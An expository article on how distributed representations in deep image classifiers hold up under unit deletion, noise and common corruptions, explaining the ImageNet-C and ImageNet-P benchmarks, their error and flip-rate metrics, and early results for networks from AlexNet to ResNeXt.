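# How well distributed representations in deep networks withstand image corruptions and distribution shift

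## Distributed codes and why they were expected to tolerate damage

Deep neural networks that recognise objects in photographs represent each picture as a pattern of activity over hundreds or thousands of simple computing elements, called a *distributed representation* or distributed code. In the 1980s psychologists and computer scientists argued that such codes should tolerate noise and partial damage, since no single element represents a whole item. Image recognition offers a practical test of this idea, because a network with a tolerant code should still recognise a dog in a photograph that is foggy, out of focus or heavily compressed. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded test photographs, measure how often networks misclassify such pictures.

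### Units, readouts and error rates

A deep network is made of *units*. In the standard account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that outputs zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives pixel values, and each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. A layer's *activation vector* is the list of its units' activations for one image. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many labelled examples, until the network's outputs are close to the labels.

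An image classifier ends in a *readout*, a linear layer that turns the last activation vector h into one score per class. The score for a class is w·h + b, where w holds that class's weights, one for each unit, and b is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A disturbance inside the network therefore causes a new error only if it changes which class scores highest.

ImageNet is the usual test dataset. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, report that it has 1.2 million training images from 1,000 classes, with 50 held-out images per class. *Top-1 error* is the percentage of held-out images for which the network's first-ranked class is wrong. A network that gets 12,000 of the 50,000 images wrong has a top-1 error of 24%, while random guessing would give 99.9%.

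The held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so the error rate on them estimates how the network will do on similar images. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Data unlike a network's training data are *out of distribution* for that network. A foggy street is out of distribution for a network trained only on images of clear weather, but not for one trained on many images of foggy streets. A *common corruption*, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, is a shift that degrades the image without changing its correct label and is not designed to fool a network.

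### Local, sparse and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways to represent items with a set of units. A *local* code gives each item its own unit. In a *distributed* code, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

Suppose a network represents animals with ten units, each either on or off. In a local code, each animal has its own unit, such as unit 1 for a cat and unit 2 for a dog, so the code can represent only ten animals. A *sparse* code has only a few units on at a time. With two on per animal, the cat might be units 1 and 4 and the dog units 1 and 7, and the code can represent 45 animals. This code already counts as distributed under the 1986 definition, because every unit belongs to nine different pairs. With five on per animal, there are 252 patterns, and each unit is on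 in half of them. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, measure sparseness as the fraction of entries that are on, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for these three codes, so a lower number means a sparser code.

Hinton and colleagues emphasised the efficiency of distributed codes. Suppose each unit responds to anything within a radius R of its own centre in a space of k dimensions. The accuracy with which n such units locate a point is proportional to n·R^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. Broadly tuned units are therefore more accurate than finely tuned ones, at least while few features are present at once. Broad tuning also means that many units represent each item and that similar items have similar patterns, so a weight change prompted by a fact about chimpanzees carries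 over to gorillas. This helps generalisation, but it also means that a small change can turn one item's pattern into that of a similar item.

### Graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as the damage grows. Hinton and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network trained to map 20 three-letter written words to randomly chosen meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 30 for features of meaning and 20 in between, and each middle unit helped code many words. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

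They then tested the network 10,000 times with one middle unit removed, and it failed 140 times. Typically the error rate rose slightly for several words without any word being lost entirely. If the 20 middle units had been a local code, with one unit per word, removing one would have erased one word in 20 and caused about 500 failures in 10,000 tests, assuming all words came up equally often.

Although the number of errors rose gradually, many of them were complete, well-formed wrong answers. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word, because its meaning units excite and inhibit one another in ways that pull a half-right pattern towards the nearest familiar one. Heavier damage, with noise on every connection of the middle units, cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, although retraining then restored it much faster than the original training had reached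 that level. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, also found a gradual decline when they damaged small networks with looping connections that they had trained on timing tasks.

Writers have used "graceful degradation" to mean different things. In *Some Myths of Connectionism*, Berkeley (1997) uses it for the ability to cope with imperfect input, such as bad handwriting or speech over background noise, and lists resistance to damage as a separate claim. He doubted that either did much to favour neural networks over other designs, since other designs might acquire the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats noisy input and destroyed units as two causes of the same mild decline. Researchers who damage only the network also use different methods. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found that modellers have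 removed units, removed connections, rescaled weights and added noise to weights or activations, often assuming that these methods are equivalent.

In an image classifier, losing units, adding noise inside them, and changing the input affect the activation vector differently. Losing units sets some entries of the vector to zero and leaves the rest of that vector unchanged. Noise inside the units adds a random amount to every entry, and these amounts are unrelated if each unit has its own source of noise. A change to the input passes through every layer and can change any entry, and all of these changes have the same cause.

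The 1986 chapter described memories that recover a whole item from a partial or partly wrong description, because the active units keep influencing one another until the pattern settles. This requires connections among the units of a layer, or feedback. A standard image classifier is *feed-forward*, meaning that activity passes only once from the pixels to the readout, so it has no settling stage to repair a damaged pattern.

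### The averaging calculation

The usual reason for expecting many units to beat noise is averaging. Let n units each carry the same quantity, each with an error of variance s², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The variance of their mean is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[(1−r)/n + r]

With s = 1, the standard deviation of the mean comes out as follows.

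| Units (n) | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Slightly correlated errors (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When units' errors are uncorrelated, averaging a hundred times as many units cuts the noise tenfold. Deleting some units has little effect: if each unit's error has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 90 units instead of 100 raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.100 to 0.105. A correlation of 0.1 between errors, which would be easy to overlook in a scatter plot, severely limits the benefit of averaging. The shared part of the error does not shrink as units are added, so the standard deviation can never fall below the square root of 0.1, about 0.32. Averaging a hundred such units reduces noise only as much as averaging about nine independent ones, and adding more units can never reduce it more than averaging ten independent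 ones would.

Corrupted images produce correlated errors across units. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, so units that respond to edges all respond more weakly. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, the units in a *feature map* apply the same weights at different positions, so a uniform change to the image affects the entire map in the same way. When noise is independent from one pixel to the next, a unit that sums over many pixels averages some of it away. The remaining errors are still correlated between neighbouring units, because those units draw on overlapping pixels.

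The threshold adds a further problem because it can turn symmetric noise into a bias, which averaging across units does not remove. If a unit outputs zero for negative sums and its sum on the clean image is exactly zero, adding symmetric Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum raises the unit's average output to about 0.4, because the function cuts off the negative half and lets the positive half through. The average across a hundred such units is still about 0.4.

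A shared shift does not always do harm, though. The mean gives every unit equal weight, whereas a real readout has positive and negative weights and only compares class scores. If a corruption moves the activation vector by d, the gap between the scores for classes A and B changes by (w_A − w_B)·d. If that product is zero, the ranking of the two classes does not change, however large d is. Redundancy alone therefore does not guarantee robustness to corrupted inputs, and the direction of the shift matters as much as its size.

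### Deleting units from trained image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ran the lost-unit test on modern networks. They trained 200 convolutional networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. They then fixed the outputs of more and more feature maps at zero, in random order, and measured accuracy at each stage. The five networks that did best on unseen images lost less accuracy than the five that did worst. The same tendency appeared across the whole set, partly as a jump between two groups of networks.

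In a separate experiment with different networks, Morcos and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to every unit, scaled to that unit's normal variability. They compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can reach high training accuracy only by memorising. The memorising networks lost accuracy sooner, as they also did when units were removed. This fits the 1986 picture in that networks that generalise better depend less on any few units. But the images were all clean, and the researchers listed test data from a different distribution as a question for future work.

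Tolerance of lost units may also reveal little about the code. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. With dropout of 10% to 30%, the networks lost almost no training accuracy until the share of units deleted exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. They proposed that a network can copy the same information into just enough units to withstand the dropout used in training. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, gave steadier protection against deletions.

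Gale and colleagues extended the copying idea, arguing that duplication can also protect local codes. If 20% of units drop out at random, a fully distributed pattern loses a fifth of its information every time, while a single dedicated unit is unaffected 80% of the time, and a few duplicates protect against the other 20%. In their small three-layer networks, the average number of units that cleanly separated one class from all others was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout and 74 with 90% dropout. The inputs were artificial bit patterns, very different from photographs, but the results still suffice to show that surviving the loss of units isn't enough to establish that a network has a distributed code, since it could have spare copies of local units instead.

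Average accuracy can also hide severe damage to individual classes. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene and then deleted single units. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Deleting a unit sensitive to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing ten at random had almost no effect. Class selectivity, the degree to which a unit prefers one class, predicted the losses on individual classes fairly well but was a poor guide to overall accuracy.

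### Small changes to the input

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes how most people in the field expected networks to handle changed inputs. A small change to a picture cannot change what kind of object it shows, so a network that generalises well should still classify the picture the same way. Formally, the network should assign a high probability to the correct class for any image within some small distance of a correctly labelled training image.

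They found that it does not hold. By searching for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, they could make every network they studied misclassify images that look unchanged to a person. Such a computed change is called an *adversarial perturbation*. The same networks seemed to have distributed codes. The images that most strongly drove a random combination of units looked as coherent as those that most strongly drove a single unit, and the researchers concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole. They judged coherence by eye, so the evidence is weak, but nothing here suggests that a distributed code had protected the networks against small changes to the input.

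Random noise did far less harm than perturbations computed to defeat the network. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Neither result predicts the effect of fog, which isn't computed to defeat a particular network and doesn't alter each pixel independently.

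## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P measure robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two tests for everyday changes such as fog. ImageNet-C measures how often a network classifies degraded photographs correctly. ImageNet-P measures how often its answer changes when a photograph changes slightly. Both start from ImageNet's 50,000 held-out images.

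### Three definitions of robustness

Write f(x) for the class that a network f gives to an image x, and y for the correct label. Ordinary accuracy is the probability P that f(x) = y for an image drawn at random. *Corruption robustness* is the same probability after a corruption c has changed the image, averaged (E) over a set of corruptions:

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

If fog and blur were the only corruptions and equally common, a network that classified 70% of foggy images and 50% of blurred images correctly would have a corruption robustness of 60%.

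*Perturbation robustness* concerns stability. It is the probability that a slight change ε leaves the network's answer as it was, averaged over a set of such changes:

E_ε [ P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ) ]

This formula does not use the correct label, so a network that classifies a cat as a dog both before and after the change counts as stable.

*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy in the worst case, under the most harmful change δ whose size stays below a small budget b:

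min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Read literally, this formula applies the same δ to every image. Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate adversarial perturbation for each image, and the corresponding measure for those is the share of images that the classifier gets right for every δ within the budget.

Szegedy and colleagues found a gap between random noise and computed perturbations on handwritten digits, and the gap also appears on photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes an ImageNet network that labeled a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" only 0.1% of the time when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 was added to every pixel value. A typical noise pattern had a length of about 31, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A deliberate search found a change of length 0.19 that produced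 the same wrong label.

Geometry explains most of the gap. Suppose the boundary between "panda" and "miniature poodle" is flat near the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.08, regardless of the noise's total length. An error rate of 0.1% then puts the boundary 3.09 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.25, which is close to the distance the search found. So a model can have a low error rate in random noise and still make an error very near the clean image, and a good score on ImageNet-C is no evidence of safety against an attacker.

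### The fifteen corruptions

ImageNet-C contains 15 corruptions in four families. The last column of the table gives AlexNet's average error, which is the baseline for the scores. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation in the number of photons | 89.4 |
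| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A picture out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78.6 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice on a lens or window | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | Stronger daylight | 56.5 |
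| Digital | Contrast | Changed lighting conditions | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6 |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image | 71.8 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | 60.7 |

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions and the full test has 3.75 million images. Short programs generate these images, and YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adapted copy of the original code with the settings for each severity.

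For Gaussian noise, the program adds a random number to every colour value, which lies between 0 and 1, and clips the result to that range. The standard deviation of the random numbers rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5. For shot noise, the program simulates counting photons. A fully bright value corresponds to an average of 60 photons at severity 1 but only 3 at severity 5, so the count varies much more relative to its average. Impulse noise sets 3% of the values to the minimum or maximum at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5.

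Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it, and the disc's radius grows with severity from 3 to 10 pixels. Zoom blur averages the picture with copies of itself enlarged by up to 10% at severity 1 and up to 30% at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the picture to between 60% and 25% of its width, depending on severity, and then enlarges it again.

The fog corruption blends each photograph with its own randomly generated cloud pattern. To make the pattern, the program starts with a coarse grid of points and gives each midpoint the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, then repeats this on progressively finer grids with smaller offsets. If the photograph's brightest value is 1, the foggy image is (x + k·cloud) / (1 + k), where x is the photograph and k is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. This shrinks the differences between the photograph's pixels to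 40% of their original size at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The contrast corruption adds no cloud but shrinks them much further, to 5% at severity 5.

ImageNet-C sets its five severity levels separately for each corruption, so different corruptions at the same level are not equally hard. Averaged over the five levels, brightness raises AlexNet's error by 13 percentage points and impulse noise raises it by 49.

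### The rule about training

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well networks handle corruptions they have not seen before, as people handle a new photo filter. A network trained on the test corruptions would score well without having this ability. Earlier work had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not reliably handle other kinds.

In a 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich said that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. It permits extra training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the test set, such as uniform noise. The boundary is unclear, because uniform noise is quite similar to Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions.

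Researchers can also break the rule by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained networks on small photographs with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of random image changes. They learned afterwards that its brightness and contrast changes amounted to training on two of the test corruptions, and warned readers against comparing those results directly with other papers'.

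Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four further corruptions, one per family, for choosing settings during development. These do not count towards the final score. Speckle noise adds more noise to brighter pixels. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, giving nearer ones more weight. Spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

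Let E(f, s, c) be the top-1 error of network f on corruption c at severity s. The *corruption error* adds up the network's errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. Because the corruptions differ in difficulty, each corruption error is a model's error divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

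A network can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all images, clean ones included. The *relative corruption error* removes this advantage by counting only the rise above the clean error:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. The brackets matter because the 2019 paper prints the formula without them, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once. The paper's published values show that it is subtracted at every severity. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with a clean error of 23.9%, has a corruption error of 77 on JPEG compression, which means its error rate is 77% of AlexNet's 60.7%, or about 46.7%. Subtracting the clean error at every severity gives a relative score of (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5), or about 133, and the paper reports 132. Subtracting it once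 from the sum over the five severities would give about 81.

The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders, as in this invented example with a single corruption.

| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | Rise | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 80% | 36.5 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 20% | 55% | 35 | 68.8 | 95.9 |
| B | 30% | 58% | 28 | 72.5 | 76.7 |

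Network A makes fewer mistakes than network B on both clean and corrupted images, so it is the better one to use. Network B's error rises less when the images are corrupted. The relative score is closer to the 1986 idea of graceful degradation, which concerns how much performance declines rather than where it starts. But the relative score is misleading on its own, because a network that guessed at random would have an error of 99.9% on both clean and corrupted images, and so a perfect relative score of 0.

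The choice to subtract errors rather than compare proportions also affects the conclusion. Network A's relative score of 95.9 suggests that it is hardly more robust than AlexNet, since both lose about 36 points of accuracy. But A keeps 45 of its 80 points, or 56%, while AlexNet keeps 20 of its 56.5, or 35%. Both calculations are valid, so a claim that robustness has or hasn't improved since AlexNet depends on which one the writer uses.

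### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames. It uses ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In most sequences, each frame is a slight alteration of the one before. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In the noise sequences, every frame after the first is instead the clean image with a fresh, faint layer of noise.

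The *flip probability* is the share of comparisons in which the network's first-ranked class changes. For m sequences of n frames each, with x(i, j) for frame j of sequence i, it is

FP = (number of pairs i, j with j > 1 and f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j−1))) / (m(n−1))

Suppose a network labels five frames cat, cat, dog, cat, cat. The label changes at two of the four steps between neighbouring frames, so the flip probability is 2/4. In a noise sequence, neighbouring frames aren't specially related, so each later frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The same labels then give 1/4, because only one of the four later labels differs from the first.

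A network's *flip rate* is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. The division hides large differences in flip probability between perturbations. AlexNet's answer changes in 23.5% of steps in the scaling sequences, or about seven times in 31 frames, but in 4.9% of steps in the brightness sequences. A network with a flip rate of 50% on both would still change its answer almost five times as often under scaling.

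Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second score for applications that show the user five suggestions. It counts how many places each class moves within the top five from one frame to the next, and stops counting when a class drops off the list. Swapping the first two classes adds 2 to the score, and reversing the whole list adds 12. They did not use the networks' predicted probabilities, because some networks are systematically more overconfident than others. They also found no natural way to define a relative flip rate.

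A network that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

### The AlexNet baseline and the equal weights

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives a percentage point of error more weight on an easy corruption than on a hard one. One extra point of average error adds 1.8 to the corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, but only 1.1 for impulse noise. The difference is larger in the relative score, where the same point adds 7.7 for brightness and 2.0 for impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rises so little under brightness.

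This can change which network ranks higher. Suppose a test has only those two corruptions. Network X has 30% error on brightness and 70% on impulse noise, an average of 50%, while network Y has 38% and 60%, an average of 49%. Y has the lower average error, but X has the lower mean corruption error (mCE), at 64.5 against 66.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case the score becomes the plain average error. The formula does allow any baseline, but the ranking may depend on which one is used. Fischer and Alemi reported the plain average beside the mCE, so readers can check whether the two rankings agree.

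Corruption robustness is defined with corruptions weighted by how common they are in the real world, but the mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally. The three kinds of noise therefore always make up a fifth of the score. A dashboard camera in a foggy region and a hospital scanner would need quite different weights.

An average can improve while one condition gets much worse. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adversarial training (training on adversarially perturbed images) improved the overall result, but accuracy under the strongest contrast corruption was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinarily trained network. Anyone who expects low-contrast images therefore needs the separate scores for the 15 corruption types.

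### Stored files and test pipelines

ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture from the Gaussian noise set has been corrupted twice, first by noise and then by compression. Researchers can avoid the compression by running the corruption programs themselves and passing the output directly to the network. The small PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* lets them do this with a single command.

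Accuracy can differ greatly between the stored JPEGs and freshly generated corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a network trained with added Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly at the highest level of freshly generated Gaussian noise, but only 10% of the stored JPEGs. The network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards, although the change was hard to see. The gap is probably larger than for most networks because this one was trained on uncompressed noise. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also reports significant discrepancies between stored and freshly generated images for some models, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) presents the two sets of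 results separately.

Even so, there is good reason to use the stored files. The project's instructions, which ecosyste.ms' *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* reproduces, strongly favour them because they give every research group exactly the same pixels. Freshly generated corruptions vary with the random numbers and the software. For example, YAMLE's copy of the code has a different motion blur from the original, and a later release of TensorFlow's regenerated ImageNet-C had to correct the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing.

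Such differences make small gaps between papers hard to interpret. The project's leaderboard lists an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but one group measured 80.6 for its own. That group's method reached 74.3, an improvement of 2.4 points over the leaderboard's baseline or 6.3 over its own. The second figure is the better guide to the method's effect because it compares two networks from the same laboratory.

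### CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C

Because testing on 3.75 million images takes time, many researchers use smaller versions. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide. The data record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes files of raw pixel arrays, which avoid the problem of JPEG storage. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. Both datasets have counterparts for measuring stability, as ImageNet-C has ImageNet-P.

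The corruption settings are milder for smaller images. In YAMLE's copy of the code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.38 for full-size images, 0.18 for 64-pixel images and 0.10 for 32-pixel images, so severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C is a different test from severity 5 on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

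Shrunken ImageNet-C images are no substitute for Tiny ImageNet-C. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses Tiny ImageNet-C for 64-pixel networks because downscaling might have altered the corruptions. Reducing an image from 224 to 64 pixels on each side by averaging merges about 12 pixels into one, which would cut the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 3.5, from 0.38 to about 0.11.

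### Choosing and averaging severities

Corruption error adds up a network's errors over five severities, so it doesn't show how performance declines as severity increases. A network with errors of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at severities 1 to 5 would have the same corruption error as one with 22, 22, 22, 44 and 90%, since both average 40%. The first network's error rises steadily, while the second's stays at 22% through severity 3 and then rises sharply. Judging whether a network degrades gracefully therefore requires the error at each severity.

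Reporting only one severity loses more information. In *test-time adaptation*, a deployed network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a network's confidence shifts as the images change from one of the 15 corruption types to the next. Many papers in this field report results only for severity 5. In the invented example, that would make the first network look far better, with 60% error against 90%, and hide that the second does better at severities 2, 3 and 4. Results for severity 5 alone also cannot be compared with an mCE, which covers all five levels.

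Some researchers use only part of ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network by changing its internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. Its detailed tests use two of ImageNet-C's 75 conditions, Gaussian noise and shot noise at severity 4.

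## What the first measurements showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich published the first ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores in 2019, for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Most newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet did. But several, including ResNet-50, lost at least as many points of accuracy as AlexNet between clean and corrupted images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
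|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
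| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

The number in a network's name is its number of layers. SqueezeNet has few weights. The VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, while a ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

### A lower error but a similar decline

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0. The mCE scores correspond to an average error on corrupted images of 78.9% for AlexNet and about 61% for ResNet-50, so corruption raises AlexNet's error by 35 points and ResNet-50's by 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed.

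Measured as a proportion, however, robustness did improve: AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, and ResNet-50 keeps 51%.

The two versions of VGG-19 allow a more controlled comparison because they differ mainly in batch normalization. Adding it lowered clean error by only 1.8 points but lowered mCE by 7.3 and relative mCE by 11.8.

### Large gains on fog, small gains on glass blur

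ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet varied widely between corruptions. The ResNet-50 errors below are its published scores multiplied by AlexNet's errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's error (%) | Fall (points) | ResNet-50's relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 28 | 79 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 25 | 89 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 24 | 62 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 18 | 104 |
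| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 14 | 132 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 55 | 10 | 146 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 9 | 126 |

Clean error fell by 19.6 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, so the accuracy lost to a corruption shrank only if the error on that corruption fell by more. This happened for five of the fifteen corruptions: brightness, fog, contrast, frost and defocus blur. Glass blur raised ResNet-50's error by 50 points from its clean level and AlexNet's by 39.

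Brightness and contrast changes leave an object's outlines and fine detail in place, though fainter. Glass blur, elastic transformation and JPEG compression displace or remove fine detail. The newer networks may get some of their extra accuracy on clean images from this detail and lose that gain when the detail is disrupted, but error rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Networks that lost less accuracy

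DenseNets and ResNeXts were the main exceptions. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A ResNeXt splits each block into many parallel paths and sums their outputs. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Its relative mCE is 92.8. ResNeXt-50 is one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, and its mCE is 8.5 lower. ResNeXt-101 had the lowest relative mCE, 80.1, so corruption raised its error by about a fifth less than AlexNet's.

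Multiscale networks also did well. They process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in each layer, whereas an ordinary convolutional network builds up from fine detail to the whole image over many layers. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two multiscale designs, the Multigrid network and MSDNet, each with a clean error of 24.6%. The two networks had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, about three points below ResNet-50's, and the Multigrid network was especially good on noise.

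Processing images with contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization before classification also helped. This method spreads out the brightness values in each part of an image, with a cap on how far it can amplify contrast. After five more passes through training images processed this way, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5 and its clean error from 23.87% to 23.55%. The original network did not have this extra training, which could account for a little of the gain. Removing noise from the images before classification raised mCE to 82.1, probably because the filter also erased detail from images that had no noise. Training on stylized images lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3.

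### Size and redundancy

Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity" made the largest networks more robust to image corruptions. If so, this would support the 1980s expectation that spreading information over many units protects it. Relative mCE fell by 8.2 from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 and by 8.5 from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101. They also tested CondenseNets, which are small because their designers removed many connections. One had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, and a sparser one had 28.9% and 84.6.

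Other comparisons in the same results don't fit this explanation. Relative mCE hardly changed between VGG-11 and VGG-19, and it rose slightly between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. VGG-19 has more than five times as many weights as ResNet-50 but a much higher mCE, while DenseNet-121 has about a third as many weights as ResNet-50 and a lower mCE. The sparser CondenseNet is far smaller than VGG-19 and less accurate on clean images, but it also has a lower mCE than VGG-19.

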